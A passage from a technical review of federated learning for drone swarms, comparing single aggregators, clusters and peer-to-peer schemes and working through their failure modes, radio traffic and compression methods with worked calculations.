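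The comparison also does not show how much the drones gained from one another. The fixed predictor did not learn in the orchard, so some of the improvement may come from continued training alone. A version in which each drone trained by itself would have separated the two effects, as the single-drone models in *Tiny-DroNeRF* do.

The central model easily performed best in the simplest test but lost track of the vehicles in the other two. Yu and colleagues attribute these failures to its working directly from images, which look different when the background changes. The failures are weak evidence against central training, because a central computer could have trained the same small predictor on the same boxes.

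DroneFL's computing needs are modest. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer, detection and prediction together took 0.14 seconds per image, fast enough for five images a second. One training pass took 1.76 seconds and used 14 joules, so ten passes take less than 18 seconds of each 100-second round. Yu and colleagues took these measurements on a real Raspberry Pi but only simulated the flights.

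The average data rate was 1.56 KB per second, compared with 2.46 MB per second for sending raw images, almost 1,600 times as much. The raw-image rate assumes two uncompressed images a second, so compressed video would narrow the gap, and sending only the boxes and the drone's motion would nearly close it. A drone that watches six vehicles produces 24 numbers for the boxes and 12 for its own motion in each observation. At four bytes per number and five observations a second, that is about 0.7 KB per second, although the ground station would still have to send back the trained predictor. Most of the saving comes from running a frozen detector on board, and it would remain if the training took place on the ground. Boxes also reveal far less about people than video does, which weakens the privacy argument for federated learning in this case.

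### Training for several tasks at once

The drones in DroneFL all train one model. After a disaster, a swarm may need several, for example one that detects fire and one that recognises the terrain. Yang and colleagues give each task its own aggregator, an emergency vehicle on the ground, and the vehicles exchange what they learn. A photograph can help train the models for every task if it has a label for each, but a drone works on only one task per round to save energy.

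Each model has a feature extractor in its early layers, which detects general features such as edges and textures, and a predictor, which turns these features into an answer for the task. After a round of local training, the drones return their changes to both parts, and the vehicle averages the changes to each part. It keeps the averaged predictor changes for its own task and sends a copy of the averaged extractor changes to the other vehicles, since an extractor that gets better at finding smoke may also help with terrain.

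It may also do harm, so each vehicle tests the other tasks' changes before adopting them. The effect of task *i* on task *j*, which Yang and colleagues call task affinity, is

$$\Theta_{i \to j} = 1 - \frac{L_j(G_i, G_j)}{L_j(G_j)}$$

where $L_j(G_j)$ is the error of task *j* on the vehicle's test images after it applies only its own changes, and $L_j(G_i, G_j)$ is the error after it applies both sets. If the error is 0.50 with its own changes and 0.45 with both, the affinity is 0.1. The vehicle keeps a running average and uses another task's changes only while that average is positive.

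Drones are the scarce resource, and the system divides them among the tasks using two measures. The first is how far each task lags behind. If fire detection has a running error of 1.0 and terrain recognition 0.4, an exponential formula gives them shares of 0.65 and 0.35. The second measure is how much each task's changes to the extractor raise the accuracy of all the tasks. If the shares on that measure were 0.49 and 0.51, the final weights would be the averages, 0.57 and 0.43. Drones that have kept within their energy budget join the task with the highest weight. For the others, the choice also depends on how much energy each task would use. Every task keeps a minimum number of drones.

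Yang and colleagues simulated ten drones with real aerial photographs of forests, some of them on fire. Sharing extractor changes according to affinity raised accuracy by 3.44%, while sharing all of them raised it by 3.7%. In a second comparison on the same images, sharing by affinity beat the best alternative by 0.88% with the most uneven data and 0.05% with the least uneven. Affinity mattered more for artificial tasks with conflicting requirements, such as recognising a picture's colour and its rotation, where sharing everything sometimes did worse than sharing nothing.

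The method needs labelled images on the drones for training and in the vehicles for testing. Yang and colleagues used photographs that were already labelled. At a new fire, a person or another model would have to label the swarm's images.

### If the aggregator fails

Critics object that this approach depends on a single server. A hardware fault, a network outage or an attack on that server can halt training and damage the shared model, according to *Connectivity-Aware Client Selection in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026). *Decentralized Federated Learning for UAV Networks* (2021) had already proposed training drones without a central server.

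Supporters reply that a second machine can take over if the aggregator fails. *Flotilla* (2025), a general system for federated learning, saves the training state during training. Its developers shut down the aggregator after every five rounds and restarted it on the same computer or an identical one. Accuracy developed much as it did without failures. Restarting the program took about 750 milliseconds and loading the saved state another 75, although these were only part of the total recovery time. A standby computer helps little if a power failure at a shared site shuts down both machines.

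In *A Resilient and Energy-Efficient Smart Metering Infrastructure Utilizing a Self-Organizing UAV Swarm* (2025), the operator names a backup leader before the mission, and the backup takes over at once if the leader crashes or loses contact. A leader that predicts its own failure hands over beforehand. Federated learning suits this arrangement because every drone receives the shared model in each round, so a new leader already has a recent copy and the swarm loses at most the current round.

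Losing an aggregator that only combines updates is a minor problem, since the drones can carry on with the last model they received. But DroneFL's desktop also plans the flight paths, so its failure would leave the drones without directions. *LAEI* (Park and Jung, 2026) separates the two roles in a simulated swarm, where a supervising layer assigns goals but each drone avoids obstacles and chooses its actions on board. If the supervisor fails, a backup can replace it or the drones can continue on their own.

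### When a drone cannot reach the aggregator

A drone that has lost its link to the aggregator cannot use it, even if the aggregator is working. Losing only part of a transmission is also a problem. *Partially-Observable Transmission Control for UAV-Enabled Federated Learning in IoT Networks* (2026) models a single drone that collects updates from devices on the ground. Each update travels as a series of packets, and when some are lost, the drone receives an incomplete update. Slow participants can also delay a round for everyone else.

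One reply is to move the aggregator. A drone that combines updates can change position to improve its links, which can make training faster and fairer to poorly connected participants, according to the review *Collaborative Air-Ground Sensing, Communication, Computing, Storage, and Intelligence for Low-Altitude Economy* (2026). This works less well for a widely scattered swarm, because flying towards the forest drone lengthens the link to the lake drone. DroneFL does not test this problem, because its simulated farm measures 160 by 120 m, so every drone over it is within 200 m horizontally of any computer on the site.

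### An average that suits no drone

Even with perfect links, the combined model may not fit any of the places where the drones fly. Mahmood, Shakeel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Domain-Aware Hierarchical Federated Learning for UAV Swarms Across Heterogeneous Environments* that merging updates from very different surroundings can dilute what the drones learned in each. Lu and Sun caution that imbalanced data could also make the shared model worse at detecting rarer objects. The photographs they used contain about 145,000 cars but only about 10,000 bicycles.

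Supporters answer that the drones need not share the whole model. In *An Efficient Privacy-preserving Intrusion Detection Scheme for UAV Swarm Networks* (2025), four swarms use four different kinds of data to learn to recognise attacks on their networks. A central server combines only the middle part of the model, while each swarm keeps its own input layers and final classifier.

Mahmood and colleagues apply the idea to drones that move between environments. All the drones share a base, and each environment has its own final layers, called a head. A drone compares a summary of its current data with those of the known environments and picks the matching head. If the choice is unclear, it mixes the two most likely heads. In simulations with four environments, the system learned faster than the alternatives and stayed more accurate when drones crossed between environments.

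However, specialised heads reduce sharing between drones. If only one drone has flown over the lake, the lake head is trained on that drone's data alone, and only the common base benefits from the rest of the swarm. Mahmood and colleagues also assume that the environments are known in advance, so a drone that reaches an unfamiliar one must use heads trained in other environments.

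## The case for clusters and peer-to-peer learning

A standby aggregator cannot help the part of a swarm that has lost radio contact with it. Engineers who want to remove the single aggregator argue that a swarm should keep learning no matter which machine it loses, and that short links between neighbouring drones use less energy than long links to the ground. Some propose clusters, in which several drones each combine the updates of those around them. Others propose peer-to-peer learning, in which every drone combines updates itself.

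### Lost machines and long links

*Fully Decentralized Federated Learning Based Beamforming Design for UAV Communications* (2020) argued that a central controller needs stable, continuous connections and a lot of energy, and that a swarm can rarely count on either. Replacing a failed aggregator also takes time. After restarting its server, *Flotilla* needed about 171 seconds more to complete the interrupted round. This time would vary with the model and the computers, but a swarm that flies for half an hour has time for few such delays.

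Two systems built for other kinds of devices spread the risk in different ways. In *Practical Federated Learning without a Server* (2025), a new group of participants trains in each round and one of them becomes the aggregator. Participants start work when a model arrives, so they do not have to track the current round. *ERIS* (2026) divides each update into pieces and sends them to different aggregators, so a failed link loses only one piece in that round. Accuracy stayed close to the failure-free result until about half of the links had failed, although training took more rounds.

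The argument for short links is that radio signals weaken with distance. *AirFed* (Wang, Raj and Buyya, 2025) simulates drones that provide computing power to devices on the ground, and in its model the received signal power falls with the square of the distance. At the same transmission power, a neighbour 200 m away receives 100 times as much power as a ground station 2 km away. A stronger signal can carry more data per second, and pairs of drones that are far enough apart can transmit at the same time.

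But shorter links save little energy. The drones in *AirFed* transmit at 0.5 W and use 80 W to hover, so even a radio that transmitted for the whole flight would use less than 1% as much energy as hovering. The main reason to use short links is therefore radio capacity.

### How clusters combine updates

A cluster is a group of drones, usually close together, with one member acting as the cluster head. Training with clusters adds a stage to federated averaging:

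1. Each member trains the shared model on its own data and sends the update to its cluster head.
2. The head averages its members' updates into one result.
3. The heads pass their results to a server, or to one another, and a second average produces the new shared model.
4. The new model travels back through the heads to the members.

The extra stage need not change the result. Suppose the lake and town drones form a cluster. Their first parameters were 4.0 from 100 samples and 2.0 from 300, so the head calculates 0.25 × 4.0 + 0.75 × 2.0 = 2.5. It passes on this value with the cluster's sample count, 400. Combining it with the forest drone's 1.0 from 600 samples gives 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.6, the same value a single aggregator would have calculated.

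Hafeez, Mohjazi and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain-enabled Clustered and Scalable Federated Learning (BCS-FL) Framework in UAV Networks*, give each cluster the same weight at the second stage, regardless of its sample count. In the example, that would produce 1.75, because the forest drone's 600 samples would have the same weight as the other two drones' 400.

Hafeez and colleagues' early design groups drones into clusters by distance and adds clusters until all the cluster heads can reach one another. A blockchain, a shared record that no single drone controls, registers the drones, and programs stored on it calculate the averages. The researchers compared two ways for the heads to exchange results. In "fully centralised aggregation", one randomly chosen head collects the results of all the others in each round. In the one-hop scheme, each head exchanges results only with the heads it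 can reach directly.

With 400 simulated drones in a square kilometre, conventional federated learning needed more than 3,500 messages per round, almost nine per drone. This is presumably because most updates and returned models had to pass through several other drones. The fully centralised scheme needed 35% as many messages, or roughly 1,200. In that scheme one drone still collects everything, although a different drone can do it each time.

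The one-hop scheme sent the fewest messages per round, but it needed about 50 more rounds than the fully centralised scheme to reach the same accuracy, so it may not have sent fewer messages overall. When cluster heads shared results over three hops, learning was about as fast as in the fully centralised scheme, but traffic was higher than with one hop.

*Hierarchical Federated Graph Attention Networks for Scalable and Resilient UAV Collision Avoidance* (2025) reports up to 92% less communication overhead in large swarms, based on simulations of 10 to 500 drones. The proposed system also changes how the drones coordinate to avoid collisions, so the saving probably does not come from model updates alone.

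### Grouping drones by terrain

Drones that are close together may still see very different things, so Mahmood and colleagues group drones by what they observe. Their model has a shared base and separate output layers for each environment. Each drone summarises its current data by the average and spread of each input. Every five rounds, the system compares these summaries with those of the existing clusters and favours groupings of similar drones.

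The system also forecasts where each drone is going, but uses the forecast only to choose cluster heads. It uses a drone's planned motion and the likely effect of wind to estimate the probability that the drone will leave its current environment before the clusters next merge their results. It adds 0.2 to this probability if the drone's predictions have recently become unusually uncertain, and a drone whose total is above 0.3 cannot be a head. A forest drone about to reach the city can remain in the forest cluster, but it is unlikely to lead it. Each arrangement must also keep every drone within its energy budget and every cluster within a deadline.

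Each cluster head averages its members' base layers, weighted by sample count, and combines their output layers separately for each environment. Every five rounds, a cloud server merges all the clusters' results, giving more weight to a cluster's value for a parameter if the cluster's predictions depend strongly on that parameter.

Mahmood and colleagues simulated 40 drones in four clusters over a city, a village, a forest and a lake. The drones had to recognise people, vehicles, buildings, vegetation and water, and 12 of them changed environment during the mission. The simulation represented each object as a list of 24 numbers, not an image, and shifted those numbers by a fixed amount for each environment. It also made some classes harder to tell apart, such as people and vegetation in the forest. The table compares final accuracy in a test where drones moved from the forest to the city.

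| Method | How it organises learning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | One aggregator and one shared model | 82% |
| Asynchronous federated learning | One aggregator that does not wait for slow drones | 87% |
| Fixed clusters | Clusters based on the environment in which each drone started | 90% |
| Hierarchical federated learning | Clusters that change with the drones' resources | 93% |
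| Resource-aware hierarchical learning | The same, with merging triggered by events | 95% |
| Domain-aware clusters | Clusters based on what the drones observe | About 97% |

Grouping by terrain accounts for only part of the gain. Mahmood and colleagues started with ordinary hierarchical learning, which reached 93.2% accuracy in a separate comparison, and added their components one at a time. Accuracy rose to 94.0% with the grouping of similar drones, 94.8% with the forecast, 95.6% with the separate output layers and 96.8% with the remaining parts. Adding the components in a different order might have divided the gain differently.

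The modelled energy use was 8.9 joules, compared with 8.5 for resource-aware hierarchical learning, 11.5 for the asynchronous method and 12.6 for federated averaging. These figures leave out the energy for receiving data and for sending the combined model back to the drones. Mahmood and colleagues include propulsion in the total, but a drone hovering at 80 W uses 8.9 joules in about a ninth of a second, so the totals seem too small unless a round lasts only a fraction of a second.

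The study is stronger evidence that clusters help match models to terrain than that they help a swarm survive the loss of a machine. The drones receive new combined models only from the cloud server, so a drone that lost contact with it would be left with the last version it received. Each cluster head also waits for all the updates before merging them, so one missing drone could hold up its whole cluster.

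### How peers reach agreement

Peer-to-peer learning needs neither a cloud server nor heads. Jahani, Reza and colleagues (2025), in *Mobility-Assisted Decentralized Federated Learning*, describe a common version, in which each round has two steps. Every participant first trains its own model on its own data. It then exchanges models with the neighbours in radio range and replaces its model with a weighted average of theirs and its own. The weight that participants *i* and *j* give to each other's models is

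$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \max(d_i, d_j)}$$

where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of neighbours that each has. The rest of the weight stays on the participant's own model.

Suppose the town drone is in range of both the lake drone and the forest drone, which cannot reach each other. The town drone has two neighbours, so both links have a weight of one third. The table shows how the first parameter changes over several exchanges, leaving out the training in between.

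| Exchanges | Lake | Town | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 2.33 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 2.36 | 2.33 | 2.31 |

The three models approach their plain average, 2.33, although the lake and forest drones never communicate directly. If all three drones were in range of one another, they would agree after a single exchange. Unlike the 1.6 from a single aggregator, this average is not weighted by the number of samples, so the forest drone's 600 samples have no more influence than the lake drone's 100.

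The main objection to peer-to-peer learning is that the drones' models can be slow to agree. According to *Air-Plan* (2026), the speed of agreement depends critically on the network's spectral gap, a measure of how well connected the network is. The gap is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a table with each drone's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for every pair in contact. It is 3 for three drones that can all reach one another, 1 for the same three in a chain and 0 for a network that has split. For a chain of ten drones it is about 0.1. With the weights above, the most persistent differences between the ten drones' models would take about 21 exchanges to halve, compared with fewer than two in the chain of three. Continued training also pulls the models apart between exchanges.

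Jahani and colleagues measured the effect of movement on 20 simulated learners trained to recognise handwritten digits. The learners had short-range radios and very uneven data, and some groups had no link to the rest. Average accuracy was 47.5% when no learner moved. It rose to 72.9% when three learners moved at random and carried their models between groups, and to 80.8% when those three headed for groups whose data differed most from the data around them.

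This is encouraging for drones, which move anyway, though these learners were not drones and had no other task. A drone on a search mission might have to leave its sector to carry a model elsewhere. Chance meetings can also be slow. In a test with one moving learner, the learner took about 140 rounds on average to meet all the others when it moved at random, and about 35 when it followed the best of the planned routes.

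### Peer learning in AirFed

*AirFed* applies peer-to-peer learning to drone policies. Six simulated drones serve 40 devices spread over a square kilometre. Each drone's policy sets its velocity and decides whether to process a computing task on board or forward it to another drone. The drones train their policies by reinforcement learning and share them as follows:

1. A hovering drone combines models about every 33 seconds. At its top speed of 20 m/s it does so about every 17 seconds, because its neighbours change more often.
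2. Neighbours with a strong enough signal send their parameters. They use up to 16 bits for the parameters that affect the error most and as few as 4 for those that affect it least.
3. The drone waits for a fixed time, then averages whatever has arrived with its own parameters. A lost update does not hold up the others.

Each drone's weight in the average depends on its reputation, of which 60% comes from the share of tasks it completes on time and 40% from the share of model exchanges that succeed. If two drones complete 95% of their tasks on time, but one completes all its exchanges and the other only half, their reputations are 0.97 and 0.77. The old score makes up three quarters of each new one, so a brief problem has little effect. Reputation weighting might also protect against bad updates, although each drone reports its own score. A drawback arises when drones hold different data,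 since a drone with poor reception over a forest would have less influence even if no other drone had seen one.

Wang and colleagues combined task time and energy use into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. *AirFed* scored 0.08, 42.9% below the 0.14 of IF-DDPG, a centrally controlled system that was the best of four alternatives. *AirFed* also kept 94.2% of the ground devices covered, compared with 87.5% for IF-DDPG. Both systems eventually met more than 99% of deadlines, but *AirFed* reached that level within 30 five-minute rehearsals, while IF-DDPG needed about 90.

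Most of the advantage came from sharing models. Without sharing, the cost was 0.13, and with an equal weight for every drone it was 0.11. The comparison with IF-DDPG is weaker evidence about the choice between peers and an aggregator, because the two systems also use different policies. Wang and colleagues did not test *AirFed*'s policies with a central aggregator.

*AirFed*'s often-quoted 54.5% reduction in communication is relative to a version that sends uncompressed parameters. Each drone sent 511 MB over 100 rehearsals instead of 1,122 MB. A system with a central aggregator could use the same compression. Compared with IF-DDPG, which sent 723 MB, the saving was 29.3%.

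The drones' costs settled after 30 to 40 rehearsals, or about 2.5 to 3.3 hours of simulated flight. At 27 kilojoules per rehearsal, each drone would use roughly two full batteries. Peer-to-peer learning would therefore be more useful for adjusting a policy trained on the ground than for learning one from scratch. Wang and colleagues leave drone failures and tests on real drones to future work. Their waiting rule should let the remaining drones continue after a loss, but they have not shown this.

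### Running the clusters

Clusters avoid some of the delay of reaching agreement among peers, but somebody has to organise them. Drones move, so they may soon be out of radio range of their cluster head. The study by Hafeez and colleagues avoids this problem because its drones stay within 5 m of their starting positions.

Mahmood and colleagues do let their drones move, and their clusters lasted 35.2 rounds on average, compared with 30.6 for the resource-aware method. Each search for the best arrangement took 0.18 seconds. In principle, the search checks every way of dividing the drones and choosing the heads. For 40 drones and four clusters, that means up to about 3 × 10³⁰ combinations, so the simulation presumably skipped nearly all of them. They acknowledge that their exhaustive search does not show that the method would be fast enough for large swarms. The method also needs data on every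 drone's position, energy and links in one place, which brings back some of the dependence on a central machine.

Heads also do more work than their members and may drain their batteries sooner. *Experience Constrained Hierarchical Federated Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale UAV Teams* (Huang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by passing the role among cluster members at random. Hafeez and colleagues leave heads out of training, which loses what those drones could have learned from their own data. For drones like those in *AirFed*, the extra radio traffic would use little energy compared with hovering, so battery drain is a weaker objection to clusters than the work of re-forming them.

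### No single model to inspect

With one aggregator, engineers can test each new shared model before sending it to the drones, and keep the old one if the new one is worse. Peer-to-peer learning has no central point for this test. In the swarm that *TASER* (2026) considers, each drone communicates only with its immediate neighbours, so no machine receives all the updates. The six drones in *AirFed* combine models at different times, so they may be flying with six different policies. Engineers who test one drone's policy learn little about the others unless the models are nearly identical.

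Clusters that report to a server, like those of Mahmood and colleagues, still produce one combined model that engineers can test. In a peer-to-peer swarm, each drone could check an incoming model against its own recent data before averaging it. This would catch a badly damaged model, but the lake drone has never recorded a fire, so it cannot test whether the forest drone's model has become better at detecting one. Engineers can compare all the copies after landing, but the drones will already have flown with them.

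## How much learning traffic the radio links can carry

Whether drones learn through a single aggregator, clusters or peers, they have to send model updates by radio in every round, whereas they would need to send each image only once. The total traffic therefore depends on the number of rounds as well as the size of the model. Supporters usually say the updates take little bandwidth because a training dataset is usually larger than a model, an argument made in *Federated Learning for Physical Layer Design* (2021). *FedGTD-UAVs* (2025), which trains a detector for small objects in aerial photographs, credits federated learning with saving several orders of magnitude of bandwidth compared with sending images, but gives no sizes in megabytes.

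### The sum for one round

If the drones share one radio channel and take turns, a round of federated averaging takes at least

$$t = \frac{2KS}{R}$$

seconds, where *K* is the number of drones, *S* the size of one update in bits and *R* the rate of the link in bits per second. The 2 is there because every update goes up to the aggregator and a combined model comes back. *FedPylot* (2024), a study of federated learning for cars, counts in the same way, with twice as many transmissions per round as participants.

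Suppose the lake, town and forest drones train a network with 500,000 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, each update is 2 MB, or 16 megabits. Six transfers total 96 megabits and take 96 seconds at one megabit per second. The true time would be longer because position reports use the same link and the drones have to resend lost messages.

The length of a round depends on how the radio links are arranged. If each drone has its own channel, a round takes 32 seconds however many drones there are. If the aggregator broadcasts the combined model once to all drones, a round needs four transfers and takes 64 seconds. Three peers that can all receive one another's signals need only one broadcast each, so an exchange takes 48 seconds, though they may need several exchanges to agree.

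*Digital Twins and Testbeds for Supporting AI Research with Autonomous Vehicle Networks* (Gürses, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to keep upload time from growing with the number of drones. In over-the-air computation, all the drones transmit at the same moment and their radio signals add up, so the aggregator receives the sum, which is all it needs to compute an average. With a broadcast in the other direction, the example would take 32 seconds regardless of how many drones took part. The signals have to arrive synchronized and at matching strength, which is harder when the drones are moving. The aggregator also never receives any single drone's update, so it could not reject a bad one.

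### Four nano-drones and one scene

*Tiny-DroNeRF* reports both a size and a time for each round of training in which four simulated nano-drones jointly learn an object's shape. The drones are modelled on a 27-gram quadrotor, and each holds 25 photographs. One drone, which also serves as the aggregator, first trains alone for 10,000 steps and sends the resulting model to the others. In each round after that, every drone trains for 1,000 steps, and then the drones exchange models.

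The researchers tested two versions of the exchange. When the drones sent everything, each round used 4.7 MB and took 20.16 seconds. When they left out the occupancy grid, a map of the empty parts of the scene that lets training skip them, each round used 0.52 MB and took 2.24 seconds.

Dividing size by time gives nearly the same rate in both cases:

- 4.7 MB is 37.6 megabits, and 37.6 / 20.16 = 1.87 megabits a second.
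- 0.52 MB is 4.16 megabits, and 4.16 / 2.24 = 1.86 megabits a second.

The drones' Wi-Fi chip is rated at up to 15 megabits a second, eight times as much. Four drones each sending and receiving once also makes eight transfers, so the times fit the formula above almost exactly if the radio runs at its rated maximum. They therefore look calculated rather than measured in flight. They are a little pessimistic because the drone that acts as aggregator doesn't need to exchange updates with itself, so six transfers would be enough. They also assume that the radio always reaches its top speed, which is optimistic.

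Leaving out the grid produced pictures of comparable quality, whether the drones held similar views or each had seen only one side of the object. This makes sense because a drone can rebuild the grid by using its own copy of the network to find which places are empty. The uneven split of views reduced quality much more. When each drone saw only its own side, the shared model was 3.25 decibels worse than one trained on all 100 photographs, which is about twice the squared error. It was still 1.7 decibels better than the best drone on its own.

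Computing slows these drones down far more than the radio does. On their small processor, 10,000 training steps take 97 minutes, so the 1,000 steps in each round take almost ten. Even the 20-second exchange would add only about 3.5% to that. Halving the computing time would shorten each round far more than any further reduction in traffic.

### Object detection at 600 kilobits a second

Larger models on slower links reverse that balance. In *Federated Learning for Object Detection*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on aerial photographs divided unevenly among four nodes, which were rented cloud computers standing in for drones. In each of ten rounds, every node trained for ten passes through its images, and a server then combined the models by federated averaging.

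The radio test used YOLO11 nano, one of the smallest detectors in its family, and limited each node to 600 kilobits per second in each direction, a deliberately harsh condition. Training ran on ordinary processors without graphics chips to imitate the computers on board a drone.

Each node had to upload about 16 MB (128 megabits) per round and download the same amount. At the cap of 600 kilobits a second, each transfer takes 213 seconds, so the transfers for ten rounds take 71 minutes. Training lasted 2 hours without the cap and 3 hours 20 minutes with it, so the calculated transfer time accounts for nearly all of the 80-minute delay.

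Without the cap, the shared YOLO11 detector reached a mean average precision of 0.698, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well a detector identifies and locates objects. Central training on all the images reached 0.705, and nodes that trained alone averaged 0.423. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe the capped run's accuracy as comparable but give no number. The cap should make very little difference to accuracy, because it delays messages without losing any, so the server still averages the same updates. Training would take longer, though, and a swarm that had to land after half an hour would have finished only one of the ten rounds.

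The cap also applied to each node separately. If four drones had to share a single channel of 600 kilobits a second, transmission alone would take 28 minutes per round, or almost five hours for ten rounds.

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues report that central training took 4 hours 30 minutes, longer than either federated run. The difference reflects computing power more than radio, because one machine processed all the images in the central run, while four machines shared them in the federated runs.

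### Whole training runs

The same calculation can be applied to complete runs. The table adds two systems from earlier sections. *An Efficient Privacy-preserving Intrusion Detection Scheme for UAV Swarm Networks* has four participants, which each exchange about 3.45 MB in both directions per round. The other system is the fire detector of Yang and colleagues, assuming that all ten drones join every round. The last two columns assume that the participants share one link and that nothing else uses it.

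| System | Update | Participants | Rounds | Total traffic | Time at 15 Mbit/s | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection | 3.45 MB | 4 | 50 | 1.4 GB | 12 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| Fire detection | 2.1 MB | 10 | 100 | 4.2 GB | 37 minutes | 9.3 hours |
| Object detection | 16 MB | 4 | 10 | 1.3 GB | 11 minutes | 2.8 hours |

Good Wi-Fi at short range would carry the traffic for two of the three runs within a half-hour flight. A link of one megabit a second would not come close to carrying any of them in that time. The model with the largest update produces the least total traffic because it needs so few rounds. A small update is therefore a poor sign of low total traffic unless the number of rounds is also known.

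Peer-to-peer learning also has to fit within the capacity of the radio links. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, each drone's 511 MB of traffic is spread over 100 five-minute rehearsals, an average of 136 kilobits a second. Six drones taking turns on one channel would need about 0.8 megabits a second continuously for more than eight hours.

One way to live with a weak link is to plan the flight around the transfers. In *Joint Trajectory, Sensing, and Computation Co-Design for UAV-Assisted Federated Edge Vision* (2026), each round is one trip. A drone receives the shared model while it flies out from the ground computer, collects images over its area, trains, and uploads its changes on the way back. The signal weakens with distance, so what counts is the average rate along the path. The model has to satisfy

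$$T \cdot \bar{R} \geq D_0$$

where *T* is the duration of the outbound flight, $\bar{R}$ the average rate and $D_0$ the size of the model. A drone that flies out 1 km at 10 metres a second has 100 seconds. At an average of one megabit a second it can receive 12.5 MB, which is enough for the intrusion detector but too little for the 16 MB object detector. It could fly more slowly, at the price of battery life. Ten rounds would also mean ten trips.

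### Ways to send less

Drones can reduce the number of communication rounds by training longer between exchanges. *A first look into the carbon footprint of federated learning* (2021) measured this on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With evenly divided data, training reached its target accuracy in 480 rounds when each device made one pass through its data per round, and in 180 rounds with five passes. With uneven data, the figures were more than 2,000 rounds for one pass and 580 for five.

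The saving in traffic requires more computing, since five passes in each of 180 rounds make 900 passes, compared with 480 before. The study found that more local training always reduced the number of rounds but not always the energy used. For drones, the figures for uneven data matter more. At five passes, uneven data made the run more than three times as long, so traffic estimates based on evenly shuffled data are likely to be far too low for a real swarm.

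**Training only part of the model.** *FedGTD-UAVs* first trains its detector centrally on public photographs. The drones then keep the early layers fixed and train and send only the later ones. With uneven data, this scored 3.5 percentage points higher than federated averaging of the whole model, which the paper attributes to whole models drifting further apart between rounds. Yu and colleagues trained only a small predictor behind a frozen detector, which cut average traffic to 1.56 KB a second. However, the frozen layers cannot improve in flight. If the public photographs contained no smoke seen through mist, the drones could learn to interpret existing features differently but not learn new ones.

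Computers usually store each model parameter in 32 bits. Sending parameters in 16 bits, called half precision, halves the traffic, and *FedPylot* used it because it is simple to add. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If these are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, they are about 0.13 apart, and rounding can erase smaller differences between parameters.

The 4-to-16-bit scheme of Wang and colleagues is meant to limit this loss. If parameters make up nearly all of the traffic, its 54.5% saving corresponds to an average of about 14.6 bits per parameter, close to the 16-bit maximum. Plain half precision would then provide most of the same saving.

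Rounding can also change a swarm's decisions. In *Federated learning in drone-based systems*, Piramuthu (2024) let drones share ranges instead of exact parameter values to protect privacy, and found that this changed the decisions based on the shared model. Piramuthu also found that more drones can make up for less information from each. This helps a swarm with many drones and weak individual links, but it doesn't reduce the load on a shared channel, because twice as many drones each sending half as much produce the same total traffic.

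A round of training barely changes most parameters, so a drone can reduce traffic by sending only the largest changes. *FedSparQ* (Medjadji, Alawadi and colleagues, 2025) sends only changes above a threshold that adapts during training, and sends them in half precision. Each participant also uses error feedback, which means it saves the changes it did not send and adds them to its next ones, so slow, steady changes arrive late instead of being lost. For example, if the threshold stays at 0.1 and a parameter changes by 0.07, the drone sends nothing and stores the 0.07. If the next round changes the parameter by another 0.06, the drone sends the total of 0.13.

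On standard image collections, with both even and uneven data, this method sent 90% fewer bytes than federated averaging, while accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to 6%. The saving is smaller than the share of omitted parameters suggests, because a drone also has to send the position of each change. If a value takes two bytes and its position four, a 90% saving means sending about one parameter in 15. The combined model sent back to the drones is harder to compress, because if ten drones each pick a different set of parameters, it may have changed in ten times as many places.

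In knowledge distillation, a small network learns to reproduce the answers of a larger one, including the probability it gives each answer. An answer of 70% mist and 30% smoke teaches the small network that the two look alike, which the label "mist" alone would not. *Federated Lightweight Intrusion Detection in Drone Swarms with Knowledge Distillation* (2026) used this method to reduce its model from 0.23 to 0.11 MB, and accuracy improved. Total traffic fell by about 70%, and average processor use on the drones fell from 17% to 12%. The method requires training the large network first, and the small one can learn its mistakes. Both models are tiny compared with an image detector, so the result may not carry over to image detection.

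These methods can be combined. If the 90% saving held for the object detector in both directions, its 16 MB would shrink to 1.6 MB, and a round at 600 kilobits a second would take 43 seconds to transmit instead of 427. None of these studies tested the combination on a detector of this size.

### When sending the images is cheaper

For central training, each drone sends its images once and receives the finished model once. If its images take up *D* and a model takes up *S*, that is *D* + *S*. Federated learning over *T* rounds needs 2*TS*. It therefore sends less only if

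$$D > (2T - 1)\,S$$

For the object detector, with ten rounds and 16 MB, the threshold is 304 MB per drone. That is about 250 uncompressed images of 640 by 640 pixels, or less than a minute of recording at five images a second. At 100 KB per compressed image, it is about 3,000 images, or ten minutes. For the fire detector, the threshold is 415 MB, or 14 minutes of compressed images. Over a single half-hour flight, federated learning might therefore use a third to a half of the traffic needed to send everything. A hundredfold saving with the object detector would require each drone to hold some 32 GB, or almost 18 hours of compressed images.

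Compressing the object detector's updates to a tenth of their size would lower the break-even point to 30 MB, or one minute of compressed images. But engineers can also reduce image traffic by sending only the images the detector was unsure about.

The nano-drones are the clearest case in which federated learning saves no traffic. Their 100 training photographs take up 2.56 MB at one byte per pixel, so each drone holds 0.64 MB. In one round, each drone sends and receives a total of 1.04 MB, excluding the occupancy grid. Sending the photographs once would use less traffic than a single round and would give a better model. The researchers' stated aim was a model better than any one drone could learn alone, and they do not justify their method by traffic savings. In their field test, a drone streamed 1,954 small greyscale frames over Wi-Fi, and the training used 1,709 of them. A drone with 1,709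 frames would hold about 44 MB, and up to 42 rounds of federated learning would use less traffic than sending those frames.

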